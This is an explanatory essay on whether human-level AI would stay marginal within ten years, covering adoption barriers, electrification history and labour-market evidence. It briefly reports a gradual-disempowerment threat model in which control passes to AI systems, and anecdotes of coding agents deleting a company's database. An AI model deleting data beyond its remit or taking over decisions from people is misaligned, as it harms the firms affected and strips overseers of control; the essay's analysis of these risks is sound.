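# Whether human-level AI could remain marginal in human affairs in the near term, and who bears the burden of proof

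## What it means to say that human-level AI would stay marginal

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation ten years earlier to "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations.

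Some researchers expect human-level AI to cause explosive economic growth. Others expect people to lose control of the machines, and perhaps to die out. A number of economists and computer scientists expect neither within the next decade or so. They argue that people and firms adopt new technology slowly, that some tasks hold back all the others, and that there are limits to what intelligence can achieve. Their position is easy to confuse with the belief that human-level AI is a long way off, or that AI will never matter.

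### Terms and measures

The definition of human-level AI covers cognitive work: programming, diagnosis, planning, negotiation and research. It requires neither consciousness nor a body, so a system that can't fold laundry could still meet it. It also sets a lower bar than superintelligence, which usually means a system far better than the best people at nearly everything. The term "AGI" is less reliable. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has shifted since only technical papers used it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the same milestone, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test.

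Systems of late 2026 meet the definition in part. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list other kinds of feats, including the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Most of these tasks had a clear goal and an answer that someone could check. People also did much of the steering. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted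 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge pointed Claude towards a promising approach before it went beyond his own command of the mathematics, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that human researchers still set the agenda and have to make sense of the results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to figures that the AGI Society takes from the test's makers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objected on 22 November, in a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that there is still no car that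 can drive itself everywhere and no robot that comes close to an eight-year-old child. His examples are largely physical, and they count more against the claim that superintelligence has arrived than against the claim that current systems meet the definition used here. None of these results shows that AI can do most skilled desk jobs for months on end with no more supervision than a person needs, which would settle the matter.

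AI stays marginal if, within a stated period, it has no effect that stands out from ordinary variation on measures such as economic growth, employment and security. Output in rich countries usually grows by one to three per cent a year, and a recession or recovery can move that figure by several points. An AI boom that added a tenth of a point would therefore be marginal, even though it would be worth a great deal of money, while a lasting rise in growth to five per cent would stand out. Employment is compared with the normal swing of the business cycle, so a fall in work or wages across large occupations would stand out if no recession explained it. In security, which covers war, terrorism, cyberattacks and the military balance between states, a single event could be enough.

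The fourth measure is control of major decisions, meaning whether people in practice still determine what governments, armies and large firms do. This could change without affecting the growth figures, for example if a ministry began approving every recommendation from its AI system.

A clear departure on any one of the four measures would disprove the claim that AI is marginal, so weak growth figures alone do not establish it. The departure can be good or bad. A sudden run of cures that lifted growth well above its usual range would refute the claim, and so would a war.

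"Near term" means within about ten years of the claim, unless the claim gives another period. A forecast made in 2015 ran to 2025, and one made in late 2026 runs to 2036.

### Three claims, and how strongly people make them

People who expect little from AI may hold any of three views:

- *Far off*: human-level AI will not exist for a long time.
- *Slow change*: human-level AI could arrive soon, but it would change things slowly.
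- *Small effect*: the effects would be small whenever it came.

Different evidence bears on each view. The forecast that human-level AI is far off depends on the state of research, and the events of November 2026 make it harder to defend. Those events have little bearing on the slow-change view, which depends on how long hospitals, firms and ministries take to reorganise their work. The small-effect view depends on whether more intelligence would achieve much at all, and it implies that large effects would not come later either.

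Whether human-level AI would stay marginal depends on how slowly it changes things and how small its effects are. Someone who thinks human-level AI is fifty years away may still expect it to change everything as soon as it arrives, and someone who expects slow change may still think that AI will have remade the economy by 2070.

Each view also comes in different strengths. Let *p* be the probability that human-level AI, once it exists, becomes a major force within ten years. Saying that AI *could* stay marginal means only that *p* is below 1. Saying that it *probably will* means that *p* is below 0.5. Saying that it *cannot* become a major force soon means that *p* is zero, or so close to zero that nobody need plan for it. An argument that lowers *p* from 0.7 to 0.4 is a good one, since it moves a person from "probably not marginal" to "probably marginal". But it doesn't justify "cannot",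 because a 40% chance that AI becomes a major force remains.

In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell retell a case from physics that illustrates the gap. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". He had good evidence that atomic energy *could* come to nothing, since the methods of the time used more energy than they released, but that evidence covered only the methods physicists had tried. Less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of a different method, the neutron chain reaction, and designs for reactors and bombs followed within a few years.

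The slow uptake of earlier technologies shows that a useful invention can take more than a decade to have a noticeable effect. This is evidence that human-level AI could stay marginal in the near term and, if the cases are numerous and similar enough, that it probably would. To show that AI cannot have large effects sooner, one would have to rule out every faster route, including routes that need only a handful of users. Rutherford's mistake does not discredit all claims that something is impossible. Physicists are right to say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, because a law rules out every design, but nobody has yet produced a comparable law for the effects of AI.

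### What experts said in 2015 and 2016

The best-known dismissal of the period came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015 (Robohub reposted it on 27 February that year), he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He allowed that AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", but he did not know how to work productively on anything so distant. He also argued that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", because systems that translated between English and Chinese had taken in nearly all the parallel text in existence, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than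 people did.

This is the far-off view, and Ng applied it to a particular danger. When he repeated the Mars comparison in March 2016, he was talking about "killer robots", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In a written answer in *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he applied it to "evil superintelligence". He never extended it to employment. In the 2015 interview he worried that smarter machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers, and at a conference that year he named widespread unemployment as the worst case, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). On employment, one of the four measures, Ng therefore feared an effect that would be far from marginal.

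A more official statement came in September 2016, when the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, published a 17-member panel's findings on how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. The panel wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". It also "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", a passage the project's founder quoted in slides that December (Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). By saying that such robots were probably not even possible, the panel came close to the strongest form of the claim, which requires a *p* near zero.

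Yet the same panel expected self-driving vehicles to become commonplace soon and reshape cities, and AI to take over tasks and some whole jobs, such as driving taxis and trucks. Its confidence about superhuman machines rested on the AI of the day, in which every application needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". Looking back two years later in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, two of the project's leaders, Grosz and Stone (2018), still held that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", reasoning that driving a car and folding laundry call for very different algorithms. That premise is much weaker now that one model can write software, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games.

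Grosz and Stone also disclose two facts about the panel's method that limit how much we can rely on its verdict. The panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, so it reached its verdict on catastrophe without closely examining the case for it. The focus on city life also put military uses of AI outside the study's scope. The panel did discuss policing, but it left much of security unexamined.

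Oren Etzioni, who sat on the panel and ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a survey in the same month. He asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the question. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

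Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that the survey had a question about dates but none about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and still thought the danger serious. They added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni answered on 2 November 2016 that all three agreed on the need to judge statements about risk by data, and that on the rest "time will tell". Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on the logic. The survey is decent evidence of what 80 senior researchers thought about the arrival of superintelligence, but it did not cover human-level AI, which could come much earlier, or the size or speed of its effects.

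### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Some prominent researchers still think human-level AI is far off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ng as saying that AGI is "many decades away" and LeCun that it will take "years, if not decades". It places both men in the "replacement doctrine", a broad family of views on which AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the economic and political order. Not everyone in this family expects AI to be marginal. It also includes essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who on the paper's interpretation foresee the automation of most jobs. That would clearly not be marginal on the employment measure.

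Pure statements of the small-effect view are rarer. The closest is the economist Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of what AI will add, but it covers only productivity and only ten years. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. They write that AGI may come within reach in a decade or less and could bring radical change, but that its effects may also turn out to be "no larger than the internet or smartphones", at a pace to which societies can adapt. They also think progress with present methods may reach its limits by 2030.

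For that milder outcome they borrow the phrase "normal technology" from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) is the fullest statement of the slow-change view. The comparison with smartphones makes that view sound weaker than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, and they write that to call AI normal "is not to understate its impact". They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They also expect people and organisations to keep control of major decisions, with more and more human work consisting of the control of AI. They do not say how large the effects will be in the end, and they write "We do not know" about what might come after the world they describe.

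Narayanan and Kapoor call their picture "the median outcome", attach no probabilities to it and grant that they cannot be certain. They are therefore claiming that it is probable, which is much weaker than claiming that no other outcome is possible. Their main reason is that inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to adopt them and reorganising work around them each take time, and that better AI speeds up invention far more than reorganisation.

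## How slow adoption could delay the effects of AI

The slow-change view could be right even if AI keeps improving. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe "a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact". They found it strange that some people viewed their essay more favourably after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. On their account, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against the view. It would count against the view if people and organisations were changing how they work much faster than they did with earlier technologies.

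In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They find that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI arises because forecasters differ in which of these they have in mind.

### Four stages between a model and its effects

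Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from AI's development to its effects on society into four stages. *Capabilities* are what a model can do. *Products* are the tools that companies build from models. *Early adoption* is when individuals learn to use the tools. *Adaptation* is the change in organisations, laws and habits that lets a society get the full benefit. Software engineering is a good field for observing these stages because AI is unusually good at writing code, programmers adopted it quickly and few laws restrict its use.

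At the capabilities stage, researchers train a model that writes better code, for example, and track its progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lists "herding" as one thing that slows this stage: researchers crowd into whichever method is working and neglect the alternatives. He also thinks that models have learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing. This can be quick in chess. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman recalls in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* that DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to try each version on real roads before they could build a better one. Where AI has to learn from real-world use, slow adoption also slows the technology's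 improvement.

Most programmers who use AI use a coding agent, a product that lets a language model read a project's files, change them and run tests. Such products take time to build because a model that can do a task may still fail at it one time in ten, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. Benchmarks measure this gap poorly. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. Another of the pair's examples, which Newman quotes in Second Thoughts, is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

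Early adoption moves only as fast as people learn to use the technology. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, recalls that programmers first tried "vibe coding", in which the user tells the agent what to build and accepts the result unread. They found it a bad way to make software that customers depend on, and began supervising agents more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite logged sessions in which only 44 per cent of agent-written code remained in the finished work, and vibe-coded changes introduced security holes at nine times the rate of changes that people made alone. The programmers were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for the whole profession.

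Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan speculates that if agents could one day write ten million lines of sound code, it would make little sense for billions of people to share one program. Each team could have its own, and software development might move from software companies to the firms that use the software. Such a change would alter who employs programmers, how they train and who pays when a program fails. Narayanan thinks adaptation will take decades and said in July 2026 that it had "not really started yet", even in software.

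### Electrification, and why the gains came late

The main evidence that adaptation takes decades comes from the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Because every machine had to be near the engine, owners stacked them in dark, multi-storey buildings. When electric motors became available, most owners replaced the engine with one large motor, left the shafts, belts and building as they were, and gained little, according to the retelling of David's paper in Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika* ("New Motor, Old Factory").

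The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the shafts, move into bright single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. Narayanan adds that the new layout required different ways of training, hiring and dismissing workers, and new labour laws. The benefits came in the 1920s, about forty years after electricity first entered the factories.

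Buteau, in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, cites some of David's figures on electrification. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than five per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and three per cent of homes had electric light. Between 1919 and 1929, the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) sped up by five percentage points. David found that this acceleration correlated with the installation of small motors on individual machines. The correlation supports his explanation, but well-run industries may have both bought more motors and improved for other reasons.

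Reorganisation accounts for only part of the forty years, however. In the early decades it was hard to generate enough power for factories, and later the grid was the limit, as McKinsey notes in an account of how general-purpose technologies pay off. Owners with sound buildings also had little reason to pull them down. By contrast, anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot on the day of its release, and an insurance office can reorganise around it without demolishing anything. So part of the delay in David's case has no close equivalent in office work, and forty years is probably too long an estimate there. Computers are a closer comparison. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Onedio dates the improvement in productivity to about ten years later, when firms stopped using computers as better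 typewriters and began to redesign the work. Offices had been using computers since well before 1987, so that delay was also longer than ten years.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why measured productivity may follow a J-shaped curve, falling before it rises, when firms adopt a general-purpose technology. These firms have to invest in training, new procedures and well-organised data. Accountants and statisticians count the hours staff spend on this work but mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later, the know-how raises output but nobody counts it as an input, so measured productivity rises faster than true productivity.

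Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work, so output drops to 90 and measured output per worker falls by ten per cent. After the redesign, all 100 return to production and each makes 1.2 units. Measured output rises by a third, from 90 to 120, although the new method is only a fifth more productive than the old one. If many firms are redesigning their work at the same time, the whole economy can seem to gain nothing from a technology that is about to raise output.

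The J-curve is weak evidence about whether AI will be marginal, because any run of poor figures could be either the dip before a climb or a sign that no climb is coming. A better test is whether firms that redesign their work do better than firms that don't. Figures in an Onedio column suggest that they do. About three quarters of the companies with strong results from AI had redesigned their workflows, compared with about a quarter of the rest. However, the column takes these numbers from a compilation and does not name the original survey. Firms that were already doing well may also have had more money to spend on redesign.

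### Barriers outside the model

Some obstacles to adoption are faults in the AI, which a better model would fix. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on limits "external to those systems", which an AI cannot overcome by improving its own design.

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but a hospital needs evidence of its reliability before depending on it, and that evidence takes time to collect. By a standard statistical rule, anyone who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure, however capable the system is. A computer can run those cases overnight if a good enough simulation exists, but a hospital that needs real patients has to wait for them. Societies also limit experiments on people for good reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to slow AI wherever progress depends on such experiments,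 from drug testing to economic policy.

Liability is another barrier to adoption. If a doctor follows an AI system's advice and the patient dies, a court can order the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer to pay. The system has no money or licence to lose. Whoever carries the risk will want a person to check the advice, even when the system is right more often than the person. Licensing has a similar effect, since in most countries only a qualified doctor may prescribe many drugs and only a qualified lawyer may represent a client in the higher courts. Some laws also reserve decisions for people. European data-protection law, for example, restricts decisions with legal consequences that a computer makes alone.

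These barriers affect how doctors use AI. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used it, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few doctors would hand diagnosis over entirely, because malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage it. Institutions can also be slow to change even when almost everyone would gain. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

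The economist Tyler Cowen expects what he calls human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect on economic growth to an increase from about 2 per cent a year to about 2.5, according to New Savanna's *AI won’t unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After ten years, output would be some five per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, though the extra half point would be hard to notice in any single year. Cowen also expects AI to change jobs and social status radically, without mass unemployment, so he foresees an effect that is close to marginal for growth but much less marginal in working life.

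Rules can slow the adoption of AI only as long as people keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they call their thesis a prescription as well as a description and a prediction. They expect people to stay in control of AI, partly because poorly controlled AI would be bad for business, and they recommend laws to strengthen that incentive. Someone who doubts that governments will follow the recommendation therefore has a reason to doubt the forecast.

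Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues raise such a doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do the work, a firm that keeps a person in every decision has to pay that person and wait for an answer, while a competitor that removes the person can charge less. States face the same pressure from rival states. As the economy comes to need people less, they lose strikes, taxes and other means of defending the rules. Control could pass to AI systems this way without any machine rebelling or anybody choosing the outcome.

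Simon Willison, a well-known developer, has said that supervising coding agents leaves him mentally exhausted by eleven in the morning, and Narayanan and Kapoor report the same from their own work. They argue that careless use is still rare, and that stories of agents that deleted a company's database spread precisely because such behaviour is shocking. But they also call the lack of data on poorly supervised use in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in current knowledge, so nobody can yet say how rare such use is.

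Competitive pressure is stronger in some sectors than in others. A hospital's patients cannot easily go to an unlicensed rival, and medical licensing has lasted a century even though it raised costs. But a software company or an army faces competitors that its own government cannot regulate. Kulveit and colleagues therefore make a good case that rules will weaken in sectors exposed to competition, but they give no timetable, and repealing a law can take as long as rebuilding a factory. A more serious problem for the slow-change view is that a rule could formally remain in force while officials approve whatever the system proposes, which could happen within ten years without any legislature voting for it.

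### Access and use

ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months is often cited as evidence that AI is spreading at record speed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this figure measures deployment, meaning that a product is available and people have tried it. Diffusion depends on how long people use it and for what. Two months is also too short for people to reorganise their work, and the usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends have joined.

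They add that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled to 200 million users a year later, which they took as a sign that it was running out of curious early adopters. Later growth undercut that inference. In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's population. Later evidence fits their point about depth of use better. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than one per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

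Surveys of adoption differ mainly because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks firms about their recent use of AI. The Arab News column *The long road to a post-AI world* reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, and the Business Standard column *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* reports PwC's global survey of workers. In a passage that Newman quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a study of American adults.

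| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | 3.7% in autumn 2023; between 9% and 10% in summer 2025 |
| Study of US adults, in Second Thoughts | Adults who use generative AI | 40% in August 2024 |
| The same study | Share of all working hours in which people use it | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| PwC, in Business Standard | Workers who use generative AI daily | 14% |
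| PwC, in Business Standard | Workers who use AI agents | 6% |
| McKinsey, in Arab News | Respondents who say AI contributes to operating profit | 37% in 2026 |

The study of American adults shows how large the gap between access and use can be. Two in five adults used generative AI, but they used it in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated the gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, figures that correspond to about a quarter of an hour's extra output for each hour of use. Even if the largest estimated gain came in a single year, it would be marginal on the growth measure.

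Each measure also has limitations. The Census figure gives a shop with five employees the same weight as a company with 50,000, so it can understate the share of workers whose employers use AI. The Bureau has since widened its question to cover any business function, and part of the later rise comes from the new wording. McKinsey's respondents report their own impressions of how AI affects profits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, objects that surveys of adults leave out AI that firms build into their own systems, and probably miss the heaviest users. For example, if an insurer's claims system uses a model to settle claims overnight, no employee will report any hours of use. As agents take over whole tasks, surveys of workers will become a worse guide to how much work AI does.

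People also disagree about how AI adoption compares with that of earlier technologies. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive and their owners may have used them for many more hours, so AI adoption could even be slower when measured by hours of use. The critic thinks search engines, social media and smartphones are closer comparisons, and these took years to spread, while electricity took decades. But all three spread quickly among consumers, whereas much of the change that would raise productivity has to happen inside organisations.

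AI still had only slight effects on most people's daily lives in late 2026. After a few weeks away, Lambert, who works on language models, wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) that it would have been easy not to think about AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that change feels faster to people who follow AI because each new capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to. By contrast, people bought their first computers and internet connections over several years, as prices fell, and had time to get used to them.

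### Employment so far

Employment figures are a more direct test, because employers would presumably need fewer people if AI were already doing most of their work. In the most careful early study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including teaching, journalism and software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about three per cent of their time. The records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation, and the estimates were precise enough to exclude an average effect larger than one per cent. This is strong evidence about chatbots up to 2024, but coding agents and other systems that carry out long tasks by themselves came into wide use later.

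Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) of Stanford University found a larger effect among young workers in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* used records from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. One explanation is that AI replaces more of what beginners learn from books than of what experienced workers learn on the job.

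A rival explanation for the decline is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and stopped hiring when interest rates rose in 2022, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Newcomers suffer most when firms stop hiring. The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hit all of a firm's employees equally, but not of one that made firms cut back on junior programmers in particular. The decline also began when few firms had made much use of generative AI, so AI is unlikely to have caused the earliest part of it.

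Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that employment of American software engineers of all ages is still growing, but that since ChatGPT's release it has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring, and note that the method doesn't count people who left to start their own businesses. But if the gap lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer engineers than without AI, and a shortfall that large across several large occupations would no longer be marginal.

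Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case on layoffs. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the founder of the payments company Block, announced 4,000 job cuts and said AI had made smaller teams possible, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Since March 2025 New York State has asked firms that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one, the coffee company Nespresso, had said yes, and its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 workers. Firms fill in the form themselves, and it does not record people they never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that AI reduces employment more through slower hiring than through dismissals, so the small number of layoffs attributed to AI is weak evidence about its total effect on employment.

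Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 per cent had made large staff cuts "in anticipation of" AI and only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use. They take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories. It also reveals a gap in the four-stage account, because workers can lose their jobs when employers expect AI to replace them, even if those employers have not yet reorganised to use it.

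Software may also be a poor guide to how AI will affect other work. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if AI has not caused mass layoffs in software, which has few legal barriers, most other professions should be better protected. They are right about the legal barriers, but they also argue that demand for engineers holds up because people buy far more software when it gets cheaper. They contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most of the jobs because people can eat only so much. An occupation with few legal barriers and fixed demand would have neither protection.

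### If AI could do its own integration

In all of these historical cases, people had to fit the technology into their work themselves, since an electric motor, for example, could not redesign a factory. The main objection to using electricity as a guide is that a human-level AI could, by definition, do much of the planning, programming and training that adaptation requires.

Newman's Second Thoughts gives two replies that people who expect rapid change might make. In one, AI adapts itself to the job, whereas employers had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies. In the other, established firms stay slow, but start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, adopt AI quickly and take business from everyone else. Newman is undecided. He thinks history favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone didn't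 feel as big to him when they arrived as AI does.

Narayanan again uses the electric motor to answer the idea that AI could simply take a worker's place. Factory owners expected the motor to be a drop-in replacement for the steam engine, and that did not work. The comparison shows that putting a new machine into an old arrangement can waste most of its value, but it is weaker when the machine can help design the new arrangement. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their business, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as evidence that adoption takes hard work. These engineers largely program, interview staff and test. If an AI could do most of that about as well as a skilled engineer, thousands of companies could have such help at once, and the shortage of people who know how to install AI would no longer hold them back.

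Slow adoption can result from a clumsy product as well as from people being slow to learn. Hardly anyone used OpenAI's thinking models while users had to select them from a menu. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 made the selection automatic, which removed the need to learn which model to choose. This is a small example, and choosing a model is a much simpler problem than reorganising a hospital.

An AI that could install itself would still have to wait for people. It could write a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but the regulator would have to approve them, insurers would have to agree to cover them and nurses would have to accept them. Newman notes that much of how a workplace runs exists only in the habits of its staff, so the AI might also have to watch and ask questions, like any new employee. Because of these delays, an accounting firm would adapt faster than a hospital, but both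 would take longer to adapt than the software would take to write.

New firms avoid some of these delays. A company that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace, just as a manufacturer who built a new factory in the 1920s had no shafts to remove. Some investors are buying existing businesses, such as dental and accounting practices, and rebuilding them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to say whether this is more than hype. New firms still need licences, customers and a record that an insurer will trust. How far a determined newcomer can get before the law catches up depends on the trade. Uber needed a phone app and drivers who owned cars, and it changed the taxi business in much of the world within about a decade, but a start-up that took the same approach to running a nuclear plant or an intensive-care unit would not get far.

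Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his reply to their essay disputes their claims about the speed of diffusion, but he sees the real disagreement as being about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and is surprised that they hardly discuss it. He thinks it is a mistake to estimate the obstacles to adoption from today's weak systems if far stronger ones are about to follow.

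Narayanan and Kapoor respond that self-improvement would not remove the external obstacles, since a better design does not give a system a medical licence or a record of safe use. That is a good answer for prescribing drugs, but it is less convincing for work that needs no licence, where a much better system could offer so much that customers would accept the risk and voters would ask for the rules to change. They acknowledge in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan made a similar reservation in July 2026, when he defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

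Their timetable is also vaguer about the coming decade than the word "decades" suggests. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 because they think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who share the assumptions behind *AI 2027*. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, one of the sharper critiques of their view, questions whether AI belongs in the same class as electricity, since earlier inventions assisted human thought and AI imitates it. But it concedes that anyone who doubts the labour market will be "unrecognizable in 2035" is probably closer to right than wrong.

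Slow adoption is a good reason to expect licensed and safety-critical work to change little within ten years, even if human-level AI arrives early in that period. It is a weaker reason to expect little change in office work with few legal barriers, because the AI could do much of the reorganising and new firms could do the rest. The effect on the whole economy depends on how much the slow sectors can hold back the fast ones.

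## How a few tasks that AI cannot do could limit its effect

Even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow, production would still depend on tasks that AI could not do. A hospital with a perfect diagnostic system would still need nurses to lift patients, and a builder who got architectural drawings for free would still need bricklayers. Economists who expect AI to raise growth only gradually rely heavily on this argument, which is separate from the one about slow adoption.

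### The weak-link model

A weak link is an essential task that limits output however good the other tasks become. The economist Michael Kremer published a model of such tasks in 1993 and called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares the economy to a car whose weakest parts limit its speed, even if other parts could withstand 300 miles per hour.

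In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that people now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Human-level AI could make many of those decisions, which would remove some of the weak links that limited the gains from computers, but not those that require physical work.

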